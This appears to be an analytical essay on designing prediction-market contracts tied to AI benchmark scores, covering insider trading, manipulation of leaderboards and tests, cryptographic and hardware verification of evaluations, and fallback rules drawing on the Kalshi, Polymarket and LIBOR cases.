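The simplest way to remove insiders' gain is to forbid them to trade. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* lists two groups who may not trade in a market on an Arena score: people who work for the source and anyone with "material, non-public information on the Underlying". Kalshi also prohibits trading by people who can influence the outcome.

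Each ban covers people whom another would miss. An Arena employee can't trade even without inside information. A Marlin Labs engineer can't trade after seeing Marlin 2's private test score, even though the engineer doesn't work for the source. The third ban, on people who can influence the outcome, covers the engineer even before that test, and also covers an executive who can delay a launch. This ban is harder to apply to Arena's voters, since every visitor can influence the outcome slightly. A more practical rule would bar contract holders from voting on the leaderboard, though the exchange would need Arena's help to enforce it.

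In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information to trade on prediction markets. As far as is publicly known, the employee hadn't changed any outcome.

Trading on a result early and changing it are different offences that need different remedies. Suppose a Marlin Labs engineer learns on Monday that Marlin 2 scored 63%, and the Institute will publish the score on Friday. The engineer buys 25,000 Yes contracts at 20 cents and makes $20,000. The sellers lose money to someone who already knew the score, but the contract still settles correctly. The engineer's buying may even make the price more accurate before Friday. If the engineer had instead persuaded the Institute to publish 63% for a model that scored 57%, the contract would settle incorrectly, and everyone who relied on the score would be misled.

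In the inequality, the early trader doesn't have to pay C. Averaging the score over several days won't help, because the engineer knows the true result and averaging doesn't change it. The exchange can close trading before the Institute runs the test and reopen it, if at all, after the score is public. This works well for a single scheduled test. A leaderboard that updates all month has no single point at which to close trading, so the exchange has to rely on the ban and on limits on holdings.

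A ban also works only if the exchange can connect an account to a person. Marlin Labs can help by giving the exchange a list of restricted employees and telling staff they can be fired for trading contracts on its models, though an engineer could still ask a relative to trade for them.

### Give a late push less effect

Manipulation is cheapest when it has to last only a moment. In Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, for example, pushes on the price lasted ten seconds, and the price partly fell back afterward. Dai and colleagues looked at windows in which one side had a 90% to 100% chance of winning shortly before the end. That side normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when an unusually large late push went against it.

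Singapore Management University, where one of the authors works, puts the transfer from ordinary traders at about $1.28 million, but the paper's November 2026 version attributes $8.2 million in gains over about two months to 821 digital wallets. The lower figure presumably comes from an earlier version. The higher one again relies on identifying manipulators by their profits.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled the same way, but Dai and colleagues found little sign of manipulation there. Trading in the last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and the price didn't fall back afterwards. Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price over fifteen minutes, so a push of the same size is less likely to change the winner.

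A longer contract on a test score doesn't give the same protection. Two models can stay 3 points apart on Arena for months, so a cheat may need no more votes at the end of a long contract than at the end of a short one. The exchange can get similar protection by choosing thresholds well away from the current score. The parties could also replace the single threshold with a gradual payout. If the Marlin contract paid 5 cents for each percentage point above 50%, up to a dollar at 70%, raising the score from 59.8% to 60.2% would earn 2 cents a contract instead of a dollar.

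### Averages, hidden check times and medians

Polymarket largely ended the pushes on Bitcoin's price by settling on the average price over the last 60 seconds. Averaging works against only some ways of manipulating a test score.

| Method | Average over a week | Check time unknown in advance | Median of three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight edit to a page | Strong protection | Strong protection | Usually needs a second edit |
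| Rigged Arena votes | Weak protection | Weak protection | Helps if the other sources don't use votes |
| Best of 27 versions | No protection | No protection | Helps a little, because luck differs between sources |
| Bribe at a test run once | No protection | No protection | Usually needs a second bribe |

Averaging readings over several days protects against an edit because someone will probably correct the page. If the Myrnohrad contract had required the map to show the town's capture on four of seven daily readings, an overnight edit would have affected only one. But rigged votes stay in the score until Arena finds and removes them, so a cheat can cast them before the week begins and influence all seven readings without needing more votes. Casting them early does give Arena a little longer to catch them.

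If the Institute runs a test only once, averaging the published score over several days has no effect, because the page shows the same number every day. Averaging several separate runs would reduce the effect of luck and force a dishonest employee to interfere with more than one run, but the Institute would have to pay for the extra runs.

If the check time is undisclosed, a cheat has to keep the false figure in place for longer. Suppose the check happens at a random time in a 168-hour week, and an edit survives for six hours before somebody corrects it. The edit has a 3.6% chance of being in place at the check. For a contract that starts at 20 cents, the edit then raises the probability of a payout by about 3 percentage points instead of 80, and the expected gain on 25,000 contracts falls from $20,000 to about $700.

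If an exchange employee picks the hour in advance, though, that employee has a valuable secret. Saving a copy of the page every hour and choosing one after the week ends is safer, if the choice uses a random number that nobody could have known or controlled, such as one from a specified public lottery draw. This adds some uncertainty for honest traders, because if Marlin 2 leads for four days and Pike 3 for three, the winner depends on the draw.

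Taking the median of three sources limits the effect of one bad figure, but one bad figure can still change the outcome. Suppose three laboratories run Quarry on Marlin 2 and honestly get 58%, 59% and 61%. The median is 59%, so No wins. If a trader bribes the first laboratory to report 70%, the median becomes 61% and Yes wins. One bribe is enough because the third laboratory's honest result was already above the threshold. If the honest results had been 57%, 58% and 59%, the trader would have had to bribe two laboratories.

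The median also means little unless the laboratories use the same setup, and it doesn't protect against a change to the model itself. If Marlin Labs gives all three laboratories a special version that it never intends to sell, they will report the wrong product's score even if they are honest.

For a contract on the best model, the parties could require first place on at least two of three named leaderboards, one of them with no public voting. Rigging Arena alone would then often fail. The contract would also need a rule for days when each leaderboard has a different leader. It could, for example, divide the dollar equally among the three leading models.

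## Prove that the published score came from the stated test

Position caps, averages and fines make a false score less profitable, but they don't show whether a particular score is false. Suppose the Quarry Institute posts 61% for Marlin 2, and a trader holding No contracts suspects that the figure is wrong. She could ask the Institute to prove four claims:

1. The Institute fixed the questions before the test.
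2. Marlin 2 answered them, and not some other model.
3. The Institute marked the answers with the agreed scorer.
4. The Institute didn't run the test several times and drop the bad runs.

No single technique proves all four.

### Committing to the questions

The cheapest technique relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The Institute can use this to commit itself to a test without showing it to anyone:

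1. It puts the questions, the answer key and the scorer's code into one file, adds a long random value called a salt, and computes the hash.
2. It sends the hash to the exchange, which publishes it with the date.
3. It runs the test and posts the score.
4. It publishes the file and the salt.
5. Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the published hash.

The salt matters when an outsider could guess the content. Suppose the Institute commits to Marlin 2's score on Monday and reveals it on Friday. A 500-question test has only 501 possible scores. Without a salt, a trader could hash all of them in under a second, find the match and buy contracts on Monday afternoon. A random 32-byte salt creates far too many combinations to try.

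A commitment proves only that the file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. The questions may still be bad, and an employee may have emailed them to Marlin Labs before the test. The Institute could also commit to three different tests and reveal the one that Marlin 2 passes, so the contract should accept only one hash. Once the Institute publishes the file, developers can train on the questions. If the Institute wants to reuse Quarry, it could show the file to an auditor instead, but the traders would then have to trust the auditor.

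*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) applies the same method to predictions in a test of AI forecasters on a public blockchain. Each round has about seven Polymarket questions, and for each one an AI agent gives the probability of Yes as a whole number from 0 to 10,000. The agent hashes these numbers together with the round's ID and a 32-byte salt, and submits the hash before a deadline. After the deadline it reveals the numbers and the salt, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the hash. This prevents agents from copying a rival's forecast or changing their own in response to later news.

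The salt is needed even though seven such numbers have about 10²⁸ combinations. A rival might guess that the agent uses whole percentages and stays within 10 points of each market price. That would leave 21⁷, or 1.8 billion, combinations, and a graphics card could hash them all within minutes.

A scheme like this also needs a penalty for failing to reveal a forecast. Otherwise an agent could commit to a forecast, watch the news, and withhold it if it now looks poor. Counting a missing reveal as the worst possible score would remove that incentive. The hash also doesn't prove who made the forecast, since a person could enter their own numbers under a model's name. The system is running, but the scores that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov published in April 2026 come from a simulation in which real models' names are placeholders.

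### Proving that a model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs, which for Marlin 2 are the weights. Marlin Labs would publish a hash of the weights, then attach to each answer a proof that a model with those weights gives that answer to that question. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights.

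South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to whole evaluations. They proved each answer separately and bundled the proofs into a checkable score. A further proof can cover the marking, so outsiders learn the accuracy but not the individual answers. This is fairly simple for multiple-choice questions but much harder for a coding test, because the proof would also have to cover running the code.

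Their method was very slow. The largest language model they tried had 250,000 parameters (the numbers in its weights), and a proof covering one token (a word or part of a word) took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. At that rate, a 500-question test with one-token answers would take 16 days, even for a model far too small to be useful.

Proofs have since become much faster. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. In November, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reported proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The same month, Anthropic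 released FlashProve, which it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's speed at about 110 tokens a second.

| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
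| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | 2.7 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens | 17 seconds |

Hardware and text length differ between the systems, so the table is a better guide to the trend than to how the systems rank. For comparison, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. Some published times are projections. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, measures complete model blocks only at small sizes and extrapolates to the size of GPT-2.

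A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as much computing as the answer itself, and a FlashProve proof takes about 72 to 94 times as much. But proving the answers in a modest test is now inexpensive. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving 500 answers of that length would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one processor.

The main obstacles now are limits on what the proofs cover. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and Sable's longest measured proof covers 16,384, so neither can cover a model that reasons for 100,000 tokens per question. Sable's proofs also leak a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the FlashProve paper, the formally verified protocol and the running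 code all match.

Both systems also prove the output of a modified model that calculates in whole numbers, not the output of the original. Solberg found that the modified versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. If Marlin 2 scores 61% normally but 59.5% in whole-number form, using the whole-number score changes which side the Marlin contract pays. A contract that relies on such a proof has to name the modified version as the model under test.

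Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the host commits to every intermediate number and then reveals a sample of them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12.4. This gives weaker evidence than a full proof because the check can miss an error outside the sample.

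### Running the test inside sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area whose memory the computer's owner can't read or change. The chip hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can use the signature to check which program ran.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built an evaluation system on this in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring code to the sealed area, and the developer sends the encrypted weights. The program inside decrypts both, runs the test, and issues a signed statement linking the hashes of the model, the questions and the code to the result. Held-out questions therefore stay hidden from the developer, and the auditor never sees the weights. Neither commitments nor zero-knowledge proofs can ensure that the questions stay hidden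 from the developer.

The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on rented Amazon servers. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. At 200 tokens per answer, a 500-question test would take 15 hours instead of 8 minutes.

By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, running the model in the sealed area costs 48 times as much as running it on a graphics processor ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12). The figure they report, 21.7 times, is for an ordinary CPU outside the sealed area. They expect an overhead of perhaps 5 times with newer graphics processors that have their own sealed areas, though they haven't measured this. Compression probably also lowered accuracy. The sealed model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although the two setups also differed in how much text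 the model could take in.

The parties must also trust the hardware's maker, which for the prototype is Amazon. Researchers have broken several kinds of sealed hardware, in some cases with physical access to the machine. Running the test on chips from different makers would make a false result harder to produce, but each additional chip is another place where the questions or weights could leak.

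### Is the interface serving the named model?

Most evaluators send prompts to an interface and get text back, without ever handling the model's weights. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a host can save money by quietly serving a smaller model. During a test, a developer may instead have a motive to serve a stronger model than the one it sells.

Sending the same prompt twice and comparing the answers is an unreliable check, because the answers often differ even when the service is honest. Many services choose each token partly at random. Even with that switched off, computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, while subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Solberg notes that the order can change with the software and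 with how the server groups requests. A tiny difference occasionally changes which token scores highest, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids this, which is why FlashProve and Sable use it, but their proofs can't certify answers a model has already given in the ordinary way. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's preferred tokens, and none matched throughout. That is roughly to be expected. According to Solberg, the two versions of the model disagreed on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match in full about once in 1,100 tries.

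A statistical test can get around the problem by comparing many answers at once. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the interface and the same number from a trusted copy of the model, then calculates whether the two sets plausibly come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this for four of Meta's Llama models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They found that 11 of 31 commercial interfaces gave answers distributed differently from those of the weights Meta had released. With about ten answers per prompt, their test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time.

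A difference doesn't prove fraud, since a host may have compressed the model or changed its settings. The method also needs a trusted copy, which outsiders don't have if Marlin Labs keeps its weights private. They could still compare Marlin 2's answers during the test with its answers to paying customers a week later. A difference would show that something had changed, but not which version was the real Marlin 2.

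South and colleagues suggest random challenges for private models. The host publishes a hash of its weights and answers customers at normal speed, but has to produce a proof for any answer that a customer picks, and it can't tell in advance which answers those will be. If the host swaps models on 5% of requests and can't produce proofs for those, 59 random challenges have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

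### Repeating the test

Two parties with a few thousand dollars at stake can get most of the protection they need without any advanced cryptography.

The Institute could register each run before starting it, as medical researchers do with trials, so that an unwelcome result leaves a visible gap if nobody publishes it. Each entry would give the model version, the harness settings and the hash of the test. The contract would pay on the first registered run, and the Institute would have to explain any run it didn't finish. To stop unregistered runs, the exchange could open the only account through which the Institute may reach Marlin 2, and count the requests. The Institute could still secretly open another account, but that would break an explicit rule and leave billing records.

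The Institute should also save every prompt and answer in a file, and send the exchange a hash of it on the day of the run. Once the Institute releases the file, anyone with the answer key and the scorer can mark the answers again at almost no cost. This would catch a typing error on the results page or dishonest scoring, but not answers the Institute invented before making the hash.

A second evaluator can then repeat the run with the same questions and harness. The parties should agree beforehand how large a gap between the two scores is suspicious. Suppose Marlin 2 has an even chance on 100 of the 500 questions and always gives the same result on the rest. The standard deviation is then about 1 percentage point for one run's score and about 1.4 points for the difference between two runs, so a gap of more than 3 points would need an explanation.

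That is enough to expose an invented score, but not a slightly inflated one picked from several runs. Publishing the best of five runs adds only about 1.2 points on average, which a single repeat would usually not reveal. Registration protects better against this kind of selection.

| Method | Questions fixed first | Named model answered | Agreed scorer used | No runs dropped | Cost compared with one ordinary run |
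|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Yes | No | No, but it fixes the scorer's code | No | Almost nothing extra |
| Cryptographic proof | With a commitment | Yes, for the committed weights | If the proof covers the marking | No | 41 to 94 times |
| Sealed hardware | With a commitment | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes, if the hardware is sound | No | 48 times in the 2025 prototype |
| Registered runs | If the entry includes the hash | No | No | Yes, if every run has to use one monitored account | Almost nothing extra |
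| Archived answers | No | No | Yes, by marking them again | No | Almost nothing extra |
| Second evaluator | No | Only with its own copy of the weights | Likely to expose a large error | Weak evidence | About double |

Cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware don't stop an evaluator from leaving out runs. Marlin Labs could run the test ten times, get a valid proof for each run, and publish only the best score. Registration addresses this problem directly and costs almost nothing, so every contract on a test score should require it, even if the parties also pay for proofs.

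For the Marlin contract, a commitment, registered runs, archived answers and one repeat would cost roughly twice as much as the test alone. These measures can't confirm which model was tested, because Marlin Labs could serve both evaluators the same special version. The parties would need a proof or sealed hardware to rule that out, and later challenges to show that customers get the same model. The extra expense makes sense when the contract is large and Marlin Labs won't give its weights to an evaluator.

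### A valid proof of a bad test

A model can pass all of these checks even if the test doesn't measure what the parties care about. South and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model to do well on the chosen tests and badly elsewhere, then serve that same model to everyone.

Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) ran into the same limit in *Cognitive oracles*, with a contract that awards carbon credits. A small image classifier checks from satellite photographs whether a planted forest is still growing, and a cryptographic proof shows that the classifier ran correctly. But a classifier that runs correctly can still mistake bare winter trees for dead ones, so the contract lets the landowner dispute the result before a human jury.

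A proof also would not have helped with the faulty SWE-bench task that required a function name missing from its instructions. It would have confirmed that the stated model wrote a correct repair and that the agreed scorer marked it as failed.

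## Write fallback rules for a source that fails or changes

Proofs and registered runs don't help if the score is never published. The Quarry Institute's page might be blank at noon on 31 December 2027, or show a score for a new version of the test with 430 questions instead of 500. The parties should agree on rules for such cases while neither knows who would benefit.

| Event | Possible rules | Whom each rule favours |
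|---|---|---|
| Temporary outage | Wait for the page, or use the last saved copy | Waiting favours models that are catching up. The saved copy favours the leader |
| Permanent closure | Use a named second source, pay No, or refund | The second source favours whoever does better there. A refund favours whoever was losing |
| Changed method | Keep the old method's score, convert it, or accept the new one | Accepting the new score favours whoever the change helps |
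| Corrected figure | Ignore it after the check time, or accept it for a set period | Ignoring it favours whoever gained from the error |
| Withdrawn model | Keep its last score, pay No, or pay a fair price | Paying No favours anyone who expected the withdrawal |
| Saturated test, on which the best models score close to 100% | Share the payout, refund, or move to a harder test | Sharing favours the models that caught up. A harder test favours No in a contract with a threshold |
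| Result that nobody can determine | Refund, or pay a fair price | A refund favours whoever was losing. A fair price favours neither side if the market was right |

A fallback rule can also give someone a reason to want the source to fail. Suppose Yes on Marlin 2 opened at 20 cents and now trades at 80. Someone who bought No at 80 cents now has a contract worth 20. If the Institute closes and the rule pays No, this holder gets a dollar, 80 cents more than the contract was worth. A refund returns the original 80 cents, a gain of 60. Paying the current market price gives the holder 20 cents, so they gain nothing from the closure.

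### When the page is down

Polymarket's year-end market on the best AI company has two rules for when Arena's leaderboard is unavailable, according to Polymarket Explorer. If the leaderboard is down at the check time, the market stays open and Polymarket uses the first check after the leaderboard comes back. If the leaderboard is permanently unavailable, Polymarket uses "another resolution source", which it doesn't name.

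Waiting works well for an outage of an hour. But if the page were down until 5 January, a model released on 2 January could win a market on the best model at the end of 2026. Using a copy of the page saved shortly before the check time would avoid this. Polymarket also doesn't specify how long an outage must last before it counts as permanent.

Polymarket has a different rule for its market on whether any model will reach a stated Arena score in 2026. It again waits out a temporary outage, but a permanent one settles the market as No, according to Accrue. Under this rule, Polymarket cannot choose a replacement source, and traders can allow for the risk of a closure in the price. If a model has a 30% chance of reaching the score and there is an independent 10% chance that the page closes first, Yes is worth 27 cents instead of 30. The same rule would work badly in the company market, where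 every Yes holder would lose even though some company must have the best model.

A change of web address shouldn't count as an outage. One of Kalshi's older AI contracts gives an address the leaderboard no longer uses, but Kalshi includes the address only for convenience, not as a binding term. Polymarket puts the address in the rule itself, so a trader could argue that the source has become unavailable when it has only moved.

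### Corrected figures

Kalshi ignores revisions to AI leaderboards after a contract expires. This lets it pay quickly, but whoever gained from an error keeps the money.

Kalshi can move the expiration, which makes the rule less firm. Its rulebook (Kalshi, 2025) allows this when data arrive late or something else would prevent an accurate result. Its filing on the change, *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024), gives the example of waiting until data become available. Suppose the Institute posts 59.8% for Marlin 2 on 30 December and corrects it to 60.2% on 2 January. No wins if the contract expires on time, but Yes wins if Kalshi doubts the first figure and moves the expiration to 3 January.

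Setting a period for corrections in advance is safer. The parties could accept any correction that the Institute posts within seven days of the check time and ignore later ones. This would delay payment by a week.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two corrections to the test that affected published scores in January 2026. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch could regrade the models' saved answers. The other had a faulty problem statement, so Epoch corrected it and reran every model that had scored over 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right after the corrections. On a 50-problem test, two problems are worth 4 percentage points, enough to change who wins a contract with a nearby threshold. Epoch didn't rerun models that had scored 10% or less on the corrected problem, so a contract on one of them could have settled on a score that left out this correction.

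For larger changes to a source, Kalshi can designate a new source and underlying after trading has begun. The replacements must be "objective and verifiable", a stricter condition than Polymarket's, but Arena and LiveBench would both arguably meet it, and they can have different leaders.

### Withdrawn models and saturated tests

Kalshi's TOPMODEL rules cover a model that changes its name, but not one that its developer withdraws. If the model is missing from the table when the ranking is checked, it can't be in first place, so the contract would presumably settle as No. An executive at the developer who secretly held No contracts could then profit by withdrawing the model.

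Under one golf contract, if a player withdraws before teeing off in the first round, Kalshi pays the last fair price, which it determines at its own discretion. A similar cutoff makes sense for AI tests. If Marlin Labs withdraws Marlin 2 before the Institute tests it, there is no result, so paying a fair price is reasonable. If it withdraws the model after the test, the Institute already has a valid score that the contract can use.

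A saturated test causes trouble for a contract on which model is best, but little for a contract with a threshold, where Yes wins. On a 43-question test, a model with a true score of 98% has a standard error of about 2 points, or roughly one question. If several models are that good, which one comes first depends on luck and faulty questions. The contract could, for instance, split the dollar among all models that score above 95%.

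Moving a contract to the source's next test is riskier. Epoch AI has a newer mathematics test with 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). A model that solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier might solve none of these. Moving a contract with a 90% threshold to the new test could therefore change its outcome from almost certainly Yes to almost certainly No.

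### When the exchange sets the payout

If nobody can tell whether a contract's condition was met, Kalshi can pay both sides at the last traded price. If there is no such price, or Kalshi considers it unfair, a committee makes a final decision on how to divide the money.

Kalshi used this power in the case from the first section, when it paid 26 cents on Yes and 74 cents on No. The contract was on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show on 8 February 2026. She appeared in the show, danced and mouthed the words to a song, but it was unclear whether she sang. Traders had put more than $47.3 million through Kalshi's market on who would perform, according to *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026).

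Event Horizon's *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026) reproduces the terms of Kalshi's contract, which included dancing in the definition of "performs" but later said that dancing without singing or playing an instrument did not count as a performance. Kalshi cited "ambiguity" when it divided the $1 payout between the Yes and No holders.

The Yes holder who complained to the CFTC had received $1,300 instead of $5,000 and wanted the difference, according to CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026). Kalshi replied that the rules clearly counted singing and dancing together but not dancing in the background, and that the only doubt was whether Cardi B was singing.

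That reply is hard to reconcile with the terms, since one part of them includes dancing without mentioning singing. Event Horizon includes a Yes holder's argument that the definition of "performs" was enough to settle the contract on its own. But No holders also had grounds to complain. If Kalshi's reading was right and Cardi B hadn't sung, they should have received the full payout, but they lost 26 cents of it on each contract. Steptoe reports that Polymarket settled its own contract as Yes.

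Kalshi has since rewritten the terms. The new version, *PERFORM*, leaves out dancing and requires a perceptible musical contribution, such as audible singing, rapping or playing an instrument. Under that wording, only the question of fact would have remained.

The last traded price is a flawed measure of fairness. After the halftime show, traders had seen everything Cardi B did and were betting on how Kalshi would read its own terms. Kalshi then used the price from those bets to settle the contracts. The last price can also be cheap to move. If someone holds 25,000 Yes contracts when the price is 50 cents and trading is thin, buying a few more at 60 cents just before trading stops adds $2,500 to their payout. An average over a longer period, ending before the trouble began, would be harder to move.

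Another Kalshi contract, on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office by a certain date, shows why the timing matters. Under the published terms, his death would settle the contract at the last price before he died. Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that trading continued after the first reports of his death in February 2026. Many traders expected Yes to pay a dollar. Kalshi applied the published rule and then repaid fees and net losses, which the terms didn't require. It later added the rule to its general rulebook, along with the power to stop trading if it reasonably believes such a death has happened or is imminent. A fallback rule for an AI test needs to include a similar power to stop trading, so that nobody can buy contracts at a price the rule will disregard.

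Regulators can also overrule an exchange. In July 2026, after a Michigan court issued a restraining order against it, Kalshi adopted an emergency rule to close out contracts involving Michigan residents. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) put the rule on hold and directed Kalshi to fulfil the open trades.

Some discretion is probably unavoidable, because no drafter can foresee everything. Steptoe advises exchanges to limit it and to disclose beforehand how they will handle ambiguity. A contract's references to exchange rules should also be easy to follow. Kalshi's Super Bowl notice cited Rule 6.3(c), but the January 2025 rulebook puts the power to settle at the last price in 6.3(b). Kalshi had presumably renumbered its rules, so older contract terms that cite 6.3(b) could now point to the wrong rule.

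### How LIBOR contracts changed to a new rate

Finance faced this problem on a much larger scale when LIBOR ended. The fallback in many derivatives was to ask several banks for quotes, which could cover a missing day but not the end of the rate. Many bonds fell back to the last published figure, which would have turned a floating interest rate into a fixed one for years. Bondholders often couldn't agree to new terms, and in 2022 Congress passed a law that supplied a replacement rate for contracts without a workable fallback.

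The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that writes standard terms for derivatives, published better fallbacks in 2020. They have three parts:

1. **Objective triggers.** The fallback applies after a public statement by LIBOR's administrator or a relevant authority that publication has ended or will end permanently, with no successor to continue it. A statement by LIBOR's regulator that the rate no longer represents its market also counts.
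2. **A named replacement.** For dollar contracts this is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), compounded over the interest period. SOFR comes from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt.
3. **A fixed spread.** LIBOR was usually higher than SOFR because it included the risk that a bank might fail. ISDA's terms add the median difference between the two rates over the five years before the announcement.

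The UK regulator announced the end of LIBOR on 5 March 2021, which fixed the spread for three-month dollar LIBOR at 0.26161 percentage points. If compounded SOFR is 5% a year, the contract pays 5.26161%. On $10 million, the spread is worth about $6,540 a quarter. Without it, the party receiving LIBOR would have lost that money to the party paying it.

The conversion wasn't perfectly neutral. ISDA's formula fixed the spread at the historical median, 0.26 percentage points, on a day when three-month dollar LIBOR itself was below 0.2%, so the spread was larger than the current difference between the two rates. But the parties knew the formula beforehand, and nobody could change the result after the announcement.

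### Can anyone convert one AI test into another?

A contract on an AI test can easily copy the triggers and the named replacement, but the spread is harder to copy. LIBOR and SOFR were both annual interest rates, and there were years of daily data on the difference between them. Two AI tests may have only a few models in common, and the difference in scores can vary between models.

The spread between scores may be unstable even for two versions of the same test. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's scores in the two harnesses differed by at most about 37 points at one level of reasoning effort and by at least 79 points at another, so no single number could convert one set of scores into the other, even for one model.

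The nearest thing to a common currency is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

If a contract on the best model for software lost its source and switched to the overall index, the winner would change from Fable to Astra. The software index would be a better replacement, though it wouldn't reproduce a score on any particular test.

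Conversion is more promising when a source corrects its own test and runs some of the same models on both versions. Suppose three models score 30%, 40% and 50% on an old test and 36%, 47% and 58% on the corrected one. These points lie on a line:

new score = 3 + 1.1 × old score

An old threshold of 45% would become 52.5%, but one of 90% would become 102%, which is impossible. A conversion fitted to weak models can't be trusted near the top of the scale, where contracts on frontier models often have their thresholds.

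Correcting a test may change its rankings less than its scores. After Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores rose across the board but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* on backlist, a collection of posts about AI. A contract that requires Marlin 2 to outscore a named older model on the current version of a test might not need a score conversion, if the source tests both models on that version.

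### An example with FrontierMath

Suppose two traders make a contract in March 2026 that pays $1 if Epoch AI reports by the end of the year that a model has solved at least 45 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. One buys 1,000 Yes contracts at 30 cents, and the other buys 1,000 No contracts at 70 cents. They forget to include a fallback rule.

The contract and its prices are invented, but the changes to the test are real. Epoch AI announced on 11 May that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*), and it released a corrected version on 12 June. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

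The traders could reasonably argue for any of these payments:

| Rule | Yes holder receives | No holder receives |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reading: 45 problems | $0 | $1,000 |
| Percentage reading: 90% | $1,000 | $0 |
| Refund | $300 | $700 |
| Fair price on 10 May, at 35 cents | $350 | $650 |
| Fair price on 11 June, at 48 cents | $480 | $520 |

Under the literal reading, the Yes holder would lose even if the model got a perfect score on the corrected test, because that test has only 43 problems and the contract requires 45 solutions. The Yes holder might answer that the contract refers to the original 50 problems, which Epoch still makes available, and ask for a new run on those. But Epoch later corrected or removed 19 of the 50, so even a model that solved all 31 unchanged problems would need to pass at least 14 of the 19 to reach 45. If the answer key was wrong for many of those 19, the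 model would have to give wrong answers to pass them.

The percentage reading is probably closer to what most people would mean by such a contract. Since 45 of 50 is 90%, a model would need to solve 39 of the 43 problems. Astra's score of 97.6% is well above that level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) notes that two of the 43 problems are public. Epoch seems to leave these out of the score, because 40 of the 41 unpublished problems is 97.56%, while 42 of all 43 would round to 97.7%. A contract with a threshold close to the score would have to specify whether the public problems count.

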